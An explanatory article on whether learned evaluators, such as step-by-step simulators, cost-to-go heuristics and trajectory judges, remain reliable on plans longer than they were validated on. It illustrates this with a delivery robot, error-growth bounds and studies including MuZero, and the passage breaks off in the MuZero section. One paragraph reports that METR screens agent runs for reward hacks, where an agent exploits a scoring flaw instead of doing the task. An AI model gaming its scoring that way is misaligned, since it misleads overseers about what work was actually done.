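# Whether learned evaluators can reliably score plans longer than those they were validated on

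## What it means to score a plan beyond the validated length

A learned evaluator is a trained model that scores or gives a verdict on a plan, a state along the way, or a record of actions already taken. Robots, game-playing programs and language-model agents use such models to choose between courses of action without trying each one out. For example, a delivery robot in an office building might follow plans made up of actions such as driving one section of corridor, calling the lift or handing over a parcel, and its evaluator might estimate how many minutes each plan will take to deliver the parcel. Suppose engineers have checked these estimates by timing the robot on plans of up to 10 actions, and the robot is then used in a second building where a typical plan has 50. The evaluator will still produce an estimate for the longer plans, but the 10-action checks don't show whether anyone should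 act on it.

### Training length and validation horizon

Plan length means the number of actions in a plan. The robot's long plan has length 50 whether its description is two hundred words or two thousand. Training length is the length of the longest plan or prediction in the evaluator's training data. The validation horizon is the longest plan length at which someone has compared the evaluator's scores with known outcomes.

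Suppose the engineers trained the robot's evaluator on logged deliveries of up to 6 actions. Its training length is 6, and its validation horizon is 10. Another team might train an evaluator on 30-action plans in a simulator, using guessed lift timings, and check it only on 10-action plans in the real building. Its training length is 30, but its validation horizon is still 10. For both teams, a 50-action plan is 40 actions longer than any they have checked. Their evaluators may still be accurate at that length, but the teams have no evidence about accuracy beyond the validation horizon.

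Researchers often deliberately extend the validation horizon well past the training length. In *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) trained transformers (the type of neural network behind today's language models) on plans of 11 to 100 actions and tested them on plans of 101 to 200, so the training length was 100 and the validation horizon was 200. The horizon was 200 even for the one type of planning problem on which the verdicts were no better than chance, because the tests still showed how the transformers perform at those lengths.

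How far the checks reach can also change which evaluator a team ends up with. Gros, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies*, trained neural networks to score states in nine planning domains. Training produces a slightly different version of the network after every pass through the data, and somebody has to choose which version to keep. Gros and colleagues chose in three ways from the same training run:

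- by how closely the network agreed with a conventional planner on a fixed set of problems somewhat larger than the training problems;
- by the share of such a fixed set that the network solved;
- by the share it solved on larger and larger problems, generated on the spot until the share fell below 30%.

In Transport, one of the nine domains, the chosen versions maintained an acceptable success rate on problems of up to 23, 37 and 67 objects respectively. Choosing versions on progressively larger problems gave the best result in all nine domains, without any change to the training data. Agreement with a conventional planner can be measured only on problems that the planner can solve, which limits how large they can be. Most validation horizons are short for a similar reason, since known outcomes are harder to obtain for large problems. Engineers can time a 10-action delivery in a few minutes,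 but a 50-action one might occupy the robot for an hour.

Gros and colleagues, though, measured size by the number of objects, not the number of actions. More objects usually mean longer plans, but an evaluator could handle more objects and still fail on longer plans, or the reverse. Sarrof and colleagues therefore tested the two separately, adding objects while holding plans at 100 actions, and lengthening plans while holding the number of objects fixed. The robot's engineers have the same problem, because the second building has new rooms as well as longer routes, and either could cause a bad score on a 50-action plan.

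Language-model agents have made this problem pressing. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running chart from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks how long a task these agents can complete. In May 2026 METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The hours are the time a human expert would need for a task that a model completes about half the time. They do not translate into a number of actions, and METR notes that agents often take fewer actions than people do. In November METR added tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth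 of Human Work* (2026).

### Three kinds of evaluator

One way to score the robot's plan is to simulate it. The engineers train a model f that takes a state and an action and predicts the next state, which consists of the robot's position, its remaining charge, and whether it holds the parcel. From the true starting state s₀ and the first action a₁, the model predicts ŝ₁ = f(s₀, a₁). The model then takes its own prediction as input to get ŝ₂ = f(ŝ₁, a₂), and so on to ŝ₅₀. This sequence of predictions is called a rollout, and the plan's score is the total of the predicted minutes. Only the first prediction starts from a true state, so a small one-step error (the error of a prediction made from a true state) does not guarantee that ŝ₅₀ is accurate.

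A second approach estimates the cost-to-go, which is the remaining cost or number of steps from a state to the goal. Planning researchers usually call such an estimate a heuristic. For the robot at the loading dock with a parcel for the fourth floor, the estimate might be 48 minutes. The evaluator scores individual states rather than plans. A planner applies it to every state that the robot could reach with one action, takes the action that leads to the lowest estimate, and repeats. Gros and colleagues used their networks in this way, but barred the planner from returning to earlier states so that it could not loop. With this approach, a longer plan means a more distant goal, so the question is whether a network trained on states a few steps from the goal gives sensible estimates for states fifty steps away.

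The remaining kind of evaluator reads the whole plan, or the whole record of a run, and returns a verdict. Sarrof and colleagues' transformers took in the initial state, the plan and the goal as one sequence and output a single word, "correct" or "incorrect". A plan is correct if every action is possible when it is reached and the goal holds at the end. The robot's plan could fail by sending it into the locked mailroom before it has fetched the key, or every action could be possible but the parcel could still end up on the wrong desk. For this kind of evaluator, a longer plan means a longer input, with more places where a single action could make the plan fail.

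When all the rules of an environment are written down, a program called an exact validator can check a plan against them without statistical errors. Such environments are good for testing learned evaluators because the validator can provide correct answers with little computation, even for plans of 200 actions. An office building with people, closed doors and an unreliable lift has no complete set of written rules for a validator to use.

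Many systems combine these designs, for instance by rolling a model forward for a few actions and estimating the cost-to-go from there. Such a system can fail in the rollout, the estimate, or both.

### Three meanings of "reliable"

An evaluator might be called reliable because its scores are close to the truth, because it ranks plans in the right order, or because it accepts plans that work and rejects those that don't. An evaluator can do very well by one of these standards and very badly by another. Suppose the robot has four possible 50-action plans for one delivery and a battery that lasts 60 minutes. The engineers have two versions of the evaluator, and in this case they time all four plans.

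| Route | True minutes | Score from version A | Score from version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | 50 | 30 | 54 |
| Courtyard | 55 | 33 | 52 |
| Lift | 65 | 39 | 67 |
| Basement | 80 | 48 | 79 |

Version A is wrong by 25 minutes on average and version B by 2.5. Yet version A ranks the routes correctly, because all its scores are 60% of the true values and multiplying by a constant factor doesn't change the order. Version B swaps the first two routes, so a planner that picks the lowest score would send the robot through the courtyard and lose five minutes. Kendall's rank correlation, a common measure of order, is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Version A gets all 6 pairs right and scores 1, while version B gets 5 right and 1 wrong and scores 0.67.

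If the engineers accept only plans with a score of 60 minutes or less, version A accepts all four routes, including the lift and basement routes, where the robot would run out of battery on the way. Its sensitivity, the share of workable plans it accepts, is 100%, and its specificity, the share of unworkable plans it rejects, is zero. Version B judges all four routes correctly. Version A is therefore the better evaluator for choosing a route, but it is useless for deciding whether the robot should set off at all.

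Greedy best-first search always explores next from the state with the lowest estimated cost-to-go, so only the order of the scores affects which states it explores. *Sample Complexity of Learning Heuristic Functions for Greedy-Best-First and A\* Search* (2022) contains a short proof that two sets of scores with the same order, and the same rule for ties, lead this search through exactly the same steps. *Learning to Rank for Synthesizing Planning Heuristics* (2016) had earlier reported from experiments that Kendall's rank correlation indicated a heuristic's quality for greedy search better than the size of its errors did.

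The proof does not carry over to every planner. A* search, another standard method, adds the cost already spent to the estimated cost-to-go and explores from the state with the lowest sum. Suppose the robot could continue from state X, with 10 minutes spent and 30 to go, or from state Y, with 25 spent and 10 to go. The true sums are 40 and 35, so Y is better. If the estimates shrink to 60%, as in version A, the sums become 28 and 31, and X looks better even though the order of the two estimates has not changed. *Optimize Planning Heuristics to Rank, not to Estimate Cost-to-Goal* (2023) showed this kind of mismatch in experiments, where heuristics trained to give the right order for greedy search could do poorly in A*. Its remedy was to train heuristics on the order that each search relies on.

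Not everyone accepts that order is the better training target. *On Using Admissible Bounds for Learning Forward Search Heuristics* (2023) points out that people often want the number itself, as when a driver wants to know the travel time as well as which way to turn. In its own comparison, models trained to estimate the cost-to-go did better overall than the ranking method from *Optimize Planning Heuristics to Rank, not to Estimate Cost-to-Goal*. Each paper favours its own approach, so the choice of training target looks open. This doesn't affect the proof about greedy search, which concerns how the search uses the scores, not how to obtain them.

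Longer plans are at particular risk of being ranked in the wrong order. Version A ranked its four plans correctly despite its error because they all had 50 actions and their scores were too low by the same proportion. Another evaluator might be exact for the first 10 actions and count every later action at half its true time. It would score a plan of 50 one-minute actions at 10 + 20 = 30 minutes. A rival plan with only 10 actions takes 35 minutes, most of it spent waiting for the freight lift, and is correctly scored at 35. The planner picks the 50-action plan and loses 15 minutes. Checking the order among 10-action plans, or among 50-action plans of this type, would not have revealed the fault, which appears only when plans within the validated length compete with plans beyond it. The fault also gets worse with more candidates, because a planner that picks the lowest score out of thousands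 tends to pick a plan whose score is too low.

### Predicting and grading

So far, the evaluator has had to predict from a plan and a starting state what would happen, before the robot moved. Once the robot has made the delivery, an evaluator can instead grade the trajectory, which is the record of the actions taken and what the environment returned after each one, such as door sensor readings, camera images and the charge level. The outcome is already fixed by then, so the evaluator has to find evidence of it in that record. Researchers call a language model a judge when it decides whether a trajectory succeeded, or which of two is better.

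Errors compound only in prediction. If a rollout puts the robot on the wrong floor at action 12, the predictions for action 13 and everything after it start from the wrong floor. In a finished trajectory, the state after action 13 came from the building itself, so if a judge misreads action 12, the entry for action 13 is no less accurate.

Grading still gets harder with length, because every added action is another chance for a mistake. For example, a judge might check a run action by action, wrongly flag 1% of sound actions, and reject any run with a flagged action. If its mistakes are independent, it will reject about 10% of good 10-action runs and about 39% of good 50-action runs. In a rollout, the error rate per action can also rise, because the model is soon predicting from states unlike any in its training data.

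The evidence may also be thin or missing. Only one line in the record of a 50-action delivery might show that the robot left the parcel at desk 214 instead of 241, and a judge that overlooks that line will pass the run. If the camera never recorded the desk number, reading the record more carefully won't help. Some records are misleading, too. METR checks finished agent runs for reward hacks, in which an agent gets a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. It uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, and several people then review the flagged runs before METR settles the scores. This takes a lot of human labour, even though METR designed the tasks to have clear, automatically checkable success criteria.

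A validation horizon is therefore specific to both a model and a use. If the robot's engineers find that a language model correctly grades completed 50-action trajectories, they know it can find the evidence in records of that length. That result is very little evidence about whether the same model can predict from a 50-action plan, before the delivery, whether the parcel will arrive.

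## Learned models that predict one step at a time

Models that predict one action at a time, like the delivery robot's simulator, are convenient because every action in a log supplies a training example and a trained model can simulate a plan of any length. Each prediction becomes input for the next, so the error at action 50 depends on how the model's earlier mistakes affect its later predictions.

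### How a one-step error grows

Suppose the state is the robot's position in metres. Let sₜ be the true position after t actions, ŝₜ the predicted one, and Eₜ the distance between them. The model is f, as before, and F(sₜ, a) is the true next state in the real building. Two assumptions are enough to limit the error. First, from any true state, the model's prediction is at most e away from the truth. Second, if the model applies the same action to two different states, its predictions are at most L times as far apart as the states were.

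Adding and subtracting f(sₜ, a) splits the next error into a part that the model inherits and a part that is new:

ŝₜ₊₁ − sₜ₊₁ = [f(ŝₜ, a) − f(sₜ, a)] + [f(sₜ, a) − F(sₜ, a)]

The inherited part is at most L times Eₜ and the new part is at most e, so Eₜ₊₁ ≤ L·Eₜ + e. The rollout starts from the true state, which makes E₀ zero. The error is then at most e after one action, e + eL after two, and e + eL + eL² after three. After H actions it is at most

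e(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)) = e(L^H − 1)/(L − 1),

or simply eH when L is exactly 1. With a one-step error of a centimetre (e = 0.01), the limits are as follows.

| L | Largest error after 10 actions | Largest error after 50 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.16 m | 11.6 m |
| 1 | 0.10 m | 0.50 m |
| 0.9 | 0.065 m | 0.0995 m |

With L = 0.9, each action removes a tenth of the existing error, as when the robot steers back towards a line on the floor. The error stays below e/(1 − L), or 10 centimetres, however long the plan is. With L = 1, every centimetre of error remains, as when the robot drives without correcting itself. With L = 1.1, each action magnifies the existing error. Something similar happens when the robot reverses while towing a cart, because a small sideways swing of the cart grows with every metre.

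After 10 actions the three limits are within 10 centimetres of each other, but after 50 the largest is more than a hundred times the smallest. Engineers who check only 10-action predictions could easily miss the difference between a model that will stay accurate and one that could become useless.

These figures are upper bounds, and real errors can be much smaller. An error to the left can cancel an earlier one to the right, and few models stretch every difference by the maximum at every step. The bounds also hold only if their assumptions do. If the engineers measured e on 10-action deliveries, they don't know its value in the corridors the robot reaches at action 40.

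### From wrong states to wrong scores

A planner needs scores rather than positions, and much of what happens in an office building is random. When the robot calls the lift, a good model predicts how likely the lift is to arrive within a minute. The usual measure of error for such predictions is the total-variation distance, which is the largest gap between the predicted and true probabilities of any event. If the lift arrives within a minute 70% of the time and the model predicts 71%, the distance is 0.01.

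Suppose this distance is at most e for every action, and the robot earns a known reward between 0 and 1 in each state from which it acts. A result called the simulation lemma then limits the error in the predicted total. At the start, the model and the building agree on the state. Each action adds at most e to the distance between their distributions over states, because carrying an existing difference forward through the same probabilities cannot enlarge it. After t actions the distance is therefore at most te, a step that Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, prove in an appendix. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected reward at that point is also wrong by at most te. Adding up the H rewards gives

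e(0 + 1 + 2 + … + (H − 1)) = eH(H − 1)/2.

With e = 0.01, the error is at most 0.45 out of a possible 10 for a 10-action plan, but 49.5 out of 100 for a 100-action plan. The possible error is 110 times as large for a plan ten times as long, because a wrong state early on can make every later reward prediction wrong. Errors in predicting only the rewards are less harmful. A model that always predicts the right state but is off by 0.01 on each reward is wrong by at most 1 point over 100 actions.

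The simulation lemma's error bound is looser than necessary for long plans. Lobel and Parr (2024) point out in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* that the usual proof adds e to the misplaced probability at every action, so the total eventually exceeds 1. They instead track the overlap, the share of probability on which the model and the truth still agree. At least a fraction 1 − e of the overlap survives each action, so at least (1 − e)^t remains after t actions. For a plan of H actions, this limits the error to H − (1 − (1 − e)^H)/e.

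| Actions | Largest possible total | Simulation lemma, e = 0.01 | Overlap bound, e = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 100 | 49.5 | 36.6 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,995 | 900 |

At 1,000 actions, the lemma allows an error five times the largest total the robot could earn. The overlap bound never exceeds that total, but a bound of 900 out of a possible 1,000 is still too loose to be a useful guarantee.

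An example adapted from Lobel and Parr shows that this is also the best guarantee e alone can provide. Suppose the real robot earns a point per action and never breaks down, while the model gives it a 1% chance per action of breaking down permanently. For a 100-action plan, the model predicts 63.4 points instead of 100, an error of 36.6. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites Lobel and Parr's work as a reason to try to improve how models are trained rather than the analysis. That conclusion is fair for the overlap bound, though the older lemma did turn out to be loose.

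If the model scores every plan to within 36.6 points, the plan with the highest score could be up to 73.2 points worse than the best plan, twice the scoring error, because the model may rate the best plan 36.6 points too low and a bad one 36.6 points too high.

The lemma doesn't need a stretch factor because it treats every error as total, however small. A model that predicts a single exact position and is always off by a millimetre has a total-variation distance of 1, the worst possible, even though it would guide a delivery robot very well. For models of physical movement, the recursion is usually more informative, provided someone can estimate L.

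### Errors measured on stable and unstable systems

Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, studied which features of a system, its data and its model cause errors to grow in practice. Their main test system was artificial, with three state variables and one action:

sₜ₊₁ = A·sₜ + B·aₜ + noise

Lambert and colleagues gave the matrix A a single repeated eigenvalue, ρ, and drew its remaining entries at random for each run. If ρ is below 1, the system is stable and the effect of any disturbance eventually dies away, but if ρ is above 1, the effect keeps growing. They tried values of ρ from 0.01 to 1.1, which let them vary the system's stability while keeping everything else the same.

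They also used three simulated robots: a cart balancing a pole, a small quadrotor and a robot arm that reaches for a target. The real data came from flights of a 27-gram quadrotor and recordings of a walking four-legged robot. In the simulations, controllers with randomly chosen settings produced 100 trajectories for training and another 100 for testing.

Most of the models were neural networks with two hidden layers of 256 units. Some predicted the next state and others the change in state. Some output a single prediction, and others output a probability distribution or combined five networks into an ensemble. For comparison, Lambert and colleagues included a linear model and a baseline that always predicted zero.

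To measure the error, they started each model from a true state, supplied the actions from the test trajectory and let the model run on its own predictions. At every step, they rescaled each variable to run from 0 to 1 and computed the squared error between the predicted and recorded states. They reported the median, 65th percentile and 95th percentile of the error at each step.

The system's own dynamics mattered most. When the artificial system was stable, the error settled at a steady level after a short horizon and did not keep multiplying. As ρ approached 1 the predictions became much worse, and above 1 the errors grew so fast that Lambert and colleagues could not sensibly plot them. Other factors had less effect:

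- More noise made even the best predictions worse, but it did not make errors grow faster along the rollout.
- Going from 3 state variables to 81 made little difference to the growth of errors, as long as the larger system was not also less stable.
- On the artificial system, larger or smaller networks gave similar results, and so did more training data beyond the first 10 trajectories.
- No type of model was the most accurate on every robot.

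The stable systems also show that the recursion can greatly overestimate the error. In a two-variable version of the artificial system with ρ = 0.5, where the second variable feeds into the first at full strength, a small error can grow by about 21% in a single step. L is therefore 1.21, and with e = 0.01 the recursion allows an error of about 590 after 50 steps. But the growth is temporary. After ten steps, only 2% of the original error is left, and adding up the worst cases shows that the total can never exceed about 0.05. For long plans, ρ matters more than L because it describes long-run growth rather than the largest growth in one step.

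Lambert and colleagues found that the error usually levelled off only once the predictions were useless for control, so a level error curve does not mean that the predictions are good. For example, the model that always predicts zero did about as well as the neural networks on the simple artificial system, where stable states stay near zero. Someone who looked only at the error after 200 steps could conclude that both were reliable, even though the zero model ignores the actions and would give every plan the same score.

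Prediction error also depends on where the actions come from. A plan fixes its actions in advance, but many systems score a policy, a rule that chooses each action based on the current state. In a rollout, the policy uses the predicted state instead, so an error in the state leads to a wrong action, which leads to a still worse state. When Lambert and colleagues recomputed the actions from predicted states, errors on the simulated robots were roughly ten times as large. A validation horizon measured with recorded actions may therefore be too long for a policy.

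The same number of steps can be easier or harder to predict depending on how much time each step covers. On the real quadrotor, models trained on data with fewer readings per second were more accurate over the same number of steps, even though those steps covered more time. Lambert and colleagues suggest that longer steps help because the true change between readings is larger relative to the measurement noise. If the delivery robot's engineers merged each pair of actions into one, a 50-action plan would become a 25-action plan, and they would have to measure the validation horizon again.

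Lambert and colleagues tested models on trajectories from the same systems and the same kinds of controllers as the training data. A planner, however, searches for unusual action sequences, which these tests do not cover, and it can find ones that the model misjudges. The researchers mention that they knew of no method for checking a model's accuracy on actions that nobody has tried.

### Training on longer predictions

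One remedy is multi-step training, in which the model runs on its own predictions for several steps, as it will have to in use, whereas ordinary training gives it a true state each time and teaches it to predict the next one. The training procedure penalises the error at each step, and its adjustments account for the fact that changing the model also changes its later inputs. The game-playing program MuZero learns in a similar way.

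In *Multi-timestep Models for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Benechehab, Paolo and colleagues (2023) trained models on a task where a moving cart has to swing a pole upright. Training only on the error after two steps made one-step predictions worse but longer-range predictions better. When they combined the errors at several distances ahead, they got the best results with weights that fell exponentially with distance. Equal weights work less well because errors further ahead are larger and dominate the sum. They also trained separate networks to predict the state 2, 4, 10, 50 or 100 steps ahead in a single jump. The longer jumps gave better long-range predictions, but a network that jumps 100 steps skips the states in between, so a planner cannot add up the rewards along the way.

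A one-variable example from *A Multi-step Loss Function for Robust Learning of the Dynamics* (Benechehab, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) shows why longer targets can help. The true state shrinks to θ times its previous value at every step, and θ must be estimated from noisy measurements. Dividing the measurement after one step by the starting state gives an estimate with variance σ²/s², where s is the starting state and σ² is the variance of the noise. After two steps the state is θ²s, so dividing the measurement by s and taking the square root also estimates θ. For small noise, the variance of this estimate is about σ²/(4θ²s²). If θ is 0.9, this is only 31% of the one-step variance. If θ is below 0.5, the two-step estimate is noisier because too little of the signal is left.

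The two-step estimate is also biased when there is a lot of noise. Mixing the one-step and two-step errors kept most of the benefit without noticeable bias. In larger experiments, Benechehab and colleagues found that multi-step training helped most when measurements were noisy, and that ordinary one-step models were still hard to improve on when the dynamics were deterministic. In earlier work they describe, multi-step training helped only over two to five steps, which they attribute to weighting the steps equally.

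Multi-step training extends the training length from one step to perhaps ten, and it can make errors grow more slowly after that. But a model trained on 10-step predictions still runs on its own output at step 11, and if the real system magnifies small differences, an accurate model has to magnify them too.

Some newer models avoid the recursion within a fixed window by predicting a whole sequence of states at once. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments that used diffusion models in this way. Controllers trained with them performed better with long simulated horizons than those trained with one-step models, which already suffered severely from compounding errors at horizons of up to 5 steps. But a plan longer than the window still requires several predictions in a row, each starting where the last ended.

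### Keeping rollouts short

Another approach is to accept that the model is accurate for only a few steps and use it only for short predictions. Janner and colleagues did this in model-based policy optimization, which trains a policy partly on real experience and partly on rollouts from a learned model. Earlier methods often started their rollouts at the beginning of the task, so a 1,000-step task required very long rollouts. Janner and colleagues started theirs from states the robot had visited, at any point in the task, and ran the model for only a few steps from each. The model could then supply examples from all parts of a long task without predicting far ahead.

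Janner and colleagues first tried to derive the best rollout length from theory. Their bound adds the harm from model errors, which grows with rollout length, to the harm from using data produced by an older policy, which shrinks with it. The total is smallest at a length of zero, where the model isn't used at all, because the bound assumes the worst about how the model will perform once the policy changes. When they measured that performance, they found that models trained on more data predicted better under new policies. They revised the bound accordingly, and with a small enough model error it favoured short rollouts over none.

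On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, results were best when rollout length increased from 1 to 15 steps during training, though single-step rollouts gave much of the same benefit. Rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate to learn from. At 200 steps the model was still judged accurate enough, but the policy learned less well than with shorter rollouts. Acceptable prediction error at a given length therefore doesn't guarantee that a model is useful at that length.

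On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the method needed 300,000 steps of real experience to match what a leading model-free method of the time achieved after 3 million. But the model was not used to score a whole 1,000-step task. A separate network estimated the future reward from each state, and the model's short rollouts helped train that network. If the network's estimate is wrong for distant rewards, the model's accuracy over 15 steps will not reveal the error.

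### Replanning after every observation

A controller can also use short rollouts while the robot is running. In model predictive control, it rolls many candidate plans forward for, say, 10 actions and carries out only the first action of the best one. It then observes the true state and plans again. *Learning Powerful Policies by Using Consistent Dynamics Model* (Sodhani, Goyal and colleagues, 2019) describes the underlying distinction between a closed loop, in which the robot observes the world after every action, and an open loop, in which the model continues from its own predictions.

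Each observation resets the error in the recursion to zero, apart from measurement error. With L = 1.1 and e = 0.01, a robot that looks 10 actions ahead never relies on a prediction that is off by more than 16 centimetres, even if the delivery takes 50 actions. A single rollout of the whole delivery could be off by 11.6 metres. Replanning therefore lets the robot carry out plans much longer than the model could score.

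*SkyJEPA* (2026) trained a model of quadrotor flight entirely on simulated flights with randomly varied physical properties. A controller then used the model, without further training, to compare sampled sequences of actions during real outdoor flights. The paper also presents the model as stable over long prediction horizons, but the successful flights are mainly evidence about the model and controller together, because frequent observations can compensate for predictions that would be poor without them.

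Replanning doesn't help with decisions whose consequences lie beyond the look-ahead. Suppose the robot has to collect a key from reception at action 2 to open the mailroom at action 40. A planner that looks 10 actions ahead counts the time the detour takes but not its benefit. Adding an estimate of the cost-to-go at the end of each rollout can solve this, but the estimate then has to be reliable 30 or 40 actions ahead. The robot also can't correct every mistake afterwards. If it takes the slow freight lift, for example, replanning can't recover the lost time.

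Some decisions need a score for the whole plan before the robot moves, such as whether a 60-minute battery is enough for a delivery or what arrival time to promise. Replanning doesn't produce that score. Its short horizon also needs checking, because Lambert and colleagues report that most work on model predictive control used horizons of 20 to 30 steps, with few attempts to compare the model's accuracy at different horizons.

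### Rollouts of several hundred steps

Until recently, the usual advice was to keep rollouts short. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) challenges that advice most directly. It studies offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy has to learn from a fixed log without trying anything out. Its method, NEUBAY, uses models that predict one step at a time, but often rolls them forward for hundreds of steps.

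NEUBAY trains 100 models on the same log, uses one of them for each rollout, and measures how much the predictions of all 100 disagree during it. It stops the rollout when the disagreement exceeds the highest value found in the log. A rollout can therefore continue for a long time if it stays in familiar states. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) had already adapted rollouts to the model's uncertainty, building on the method of Janner and colleagues. Ni and colleagues removed the fixed cap on length that earlier methods of this kind had kept.

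They also added layer normalisation, a standard operation that rescales the values inside a network to a fixed overall size. This limits how far the predicted state can move in one step, so over H steps it can move at most H times that distance. For a simulated running robot, predictions without normalisation began to explode after about 10 steps, while predictions with it stayed within a reasonable range. Predictions that stay within the normal range can still be wrong, as with the level error curves that Lambert and colleagues found.

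Ni and colleagues wanted long rollouts so that their method would rely less on a network's estimate of the rewards that come after the rollout. To learn how good an action is, a method like theirs adds this estimate to the rewards predicted during the rollout. The estimate tends to be too high for actions that are missing from the log. Such methods usually discount future rewards at each step, so with a discount factor of 0.99, the estimate keeps 95% of its weight after a 5-step rollout but only 13% after 200 steps. A longer rollout thus gives more weight to the predicted rewards, which is an improvement if the model is good enough.

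In 21 of the 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the longest quarter of rollouts ran for at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task. On twelve standard datasets of simulated walking and running, the average score fell from 80.1 with the most permissive cut-off to 22.5 when rollouts stopped earlier, at a level of disagreement that a tenth of the logged data already exceeded.

Long rollouts did not make NEUBAY the best method overall. The strongest competitor averaged 83.6 on the same twelve datasets. Across all 33 datasets, NEUBAY set a new record on 7, with a statistically significant gain on 3. It did worst where the log covered only a narrow range of behaviour. On maze tasks for a four-legged robot, it averaged 28.8, against 64.9 for the best model-based method. Ni and colleagues also chose two settings for each dataset by testing policies in the true environment, which they note is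 common practice. A team with only the log could not do this and might get worse results than those published.

Since 2019, researchers have shown that one-step models can produce useful rollouts of several hundred steps when the states remain familiar. Whether a rollout stays useful seems to depend less on its length than on which states it reaches. But Ni and colleagues judged their rollouts mainly by the policies the rollouts helped train. A policy can benefit from rollouts that are roughly right on average, while accepting or rejecting a particular 300-step plan requires the prediction for that plan to be right.

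Other recent work relies less on long rollouts. *Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) uses them only to find states that the current policy is likely to reach. It then starts short rollouts from those states to estimate values and improve the policy, so the scores still come from short predictions.

*Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) compares models that predict a compressed description of the scene for robots that work from camera images. It replays the actions from 100-step segments of recorded trajectories. The models look similar at first, but from step 50 one earlier design clearly departs from the recording in several cases. By step 100, its predictions are badly corrupted in all three examples from a set of long manipulation tasks. The paper's new training method reduces this drift. The evidence is a visual comparison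 of a few examples, but it shows that a check over the first 30 or 40 steps would have missed most of the difference between the designs.

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) still lists compounding error among the main problems for learned simulators, including those that generate video. It describes long rollouts as especially fragile when a robot touches objects, cannot observe everything relevant, or takes an action that can lead to very different futures. A delivery robot faces all three conditions in a building with doors, people and lifts.

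Stopping a rollout when an ensemble disagrees requires no known outcomes, so the engineers could apply it to a 50-action plan that nobody has timed. But agreement between models is weaker evidence than a match with a measured outcome, because models trained on the same log can share the same mistake. If every logged lift ride took two minutes and the lift in the second building takes five, all 100 models may agree on two. The rollout would then continue to the end, and the predicted delivery time would be three minutes too short for every ride in the plan.

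## MuZero, trained to look five steps ahead and used to search deeper

Most learned simulators predict a full state after every action, although a planner needs only the score. MuZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, predicts only what affects the score. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues trained it on Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari video games without giving it the rules. It matched AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that searched with the real rules, in the board games and set a new record for average performance on the Atari games.

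During training, MuZero's model runs at most five actions ahead on its own predictions, but during play its search often follows and scores plans of 15 actions or more.

### Three networks and a five-step loss

MuZero has three neural networks. The representation network, h, turns recent observations o into a list of numbers called a hidden state, s⁰ = h(o). The dynamics network, g, takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state, (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ). The prediction network, f, takes a hidden state and outputs a policy and a value, (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ). The policy gives each possible next action a probability, and the value is an estimate of the total reward still to come.

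A training example might start at move 40 of a recorded game of Go. The representation network encodes the position, and the dynamics network then receives the next five recorded moves one at a time, running on its own hidden states. At every step k, the training procedure compares the three predictions with targets from the record and adds up the errors:

loss = Σ (reward error + value error + policy error), for k = 0, 1, …, K

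The loss also includes a small penalty on large network weights. K, the number of unrolled steps, was 5 in all of Schrittwieser and colleagues' experiments. The reward target is the actual reward from the game. The policy target is the share of search effort that went to each move when the program played the game. In board games, the value target is the final result. In Atari games, it is the sum of the next ten rewards and the search's estimate of all later rewards, with a discount factor of 0.997 per step.

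The five-step limit therefore applies only to how far the model runs on its own hidden states. The value at each of those states can depend on events such as who wins the game 150 moves later.

Nothing in the loss requires a hidden state to resemble the board or the screen. Researchers call a model value-equivalent if it gets rewards and values right, whatever its internal states look like. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, give an exact definition, which comes from earlier work by Grimm and colleagues. It starts from a set of policies and a set of functions v that assign values to states. The model is value-equivalent over k steps if it gives the same answer as the real environment for

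E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏv(sₖ)]

for every policy and every v in those sets, where E is the average over possible outcomes and γ is the discount factor. For example, the delivery robot's model could ignore the colour of the walls and treat two equally fast corridors as one. As with physical states, an error in one hidden state passes to the next, but it matters only if it changes a predicted reward or value.

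Whether a model is value-equivalent depends on which policies are in the set. If the robot has never crossed the courtyard, its model could be value-equivalent for every policy it has used and still be completely wrong about the courtyard. Planning in the model is certain to find the best plan only if the equivalence holds for all deterministic policies, which are rules that fix one action for each state.

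The original MuZero also assumes that each action has a single outcome, which would be wrong for the robot's unreliable lift. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists random environments among the areas where researchers have since built on MuZero.

### How the search scores a plan

MuZero chooses its moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures. Each simulation adds one hidden state to the tree, and MuZero ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games. A simulation starts from the current position and follows promising actions until it reaches one the search has not tried. The dynamics network predicts the reward and hidden state that follow, and the prediction network estimates the new state's value. MuZero adds this value to the predicted rewards along the path, with discounting, and uses the total to update the average score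 Q of every action on the path.

At each branch, the simulation takes the action with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this action)

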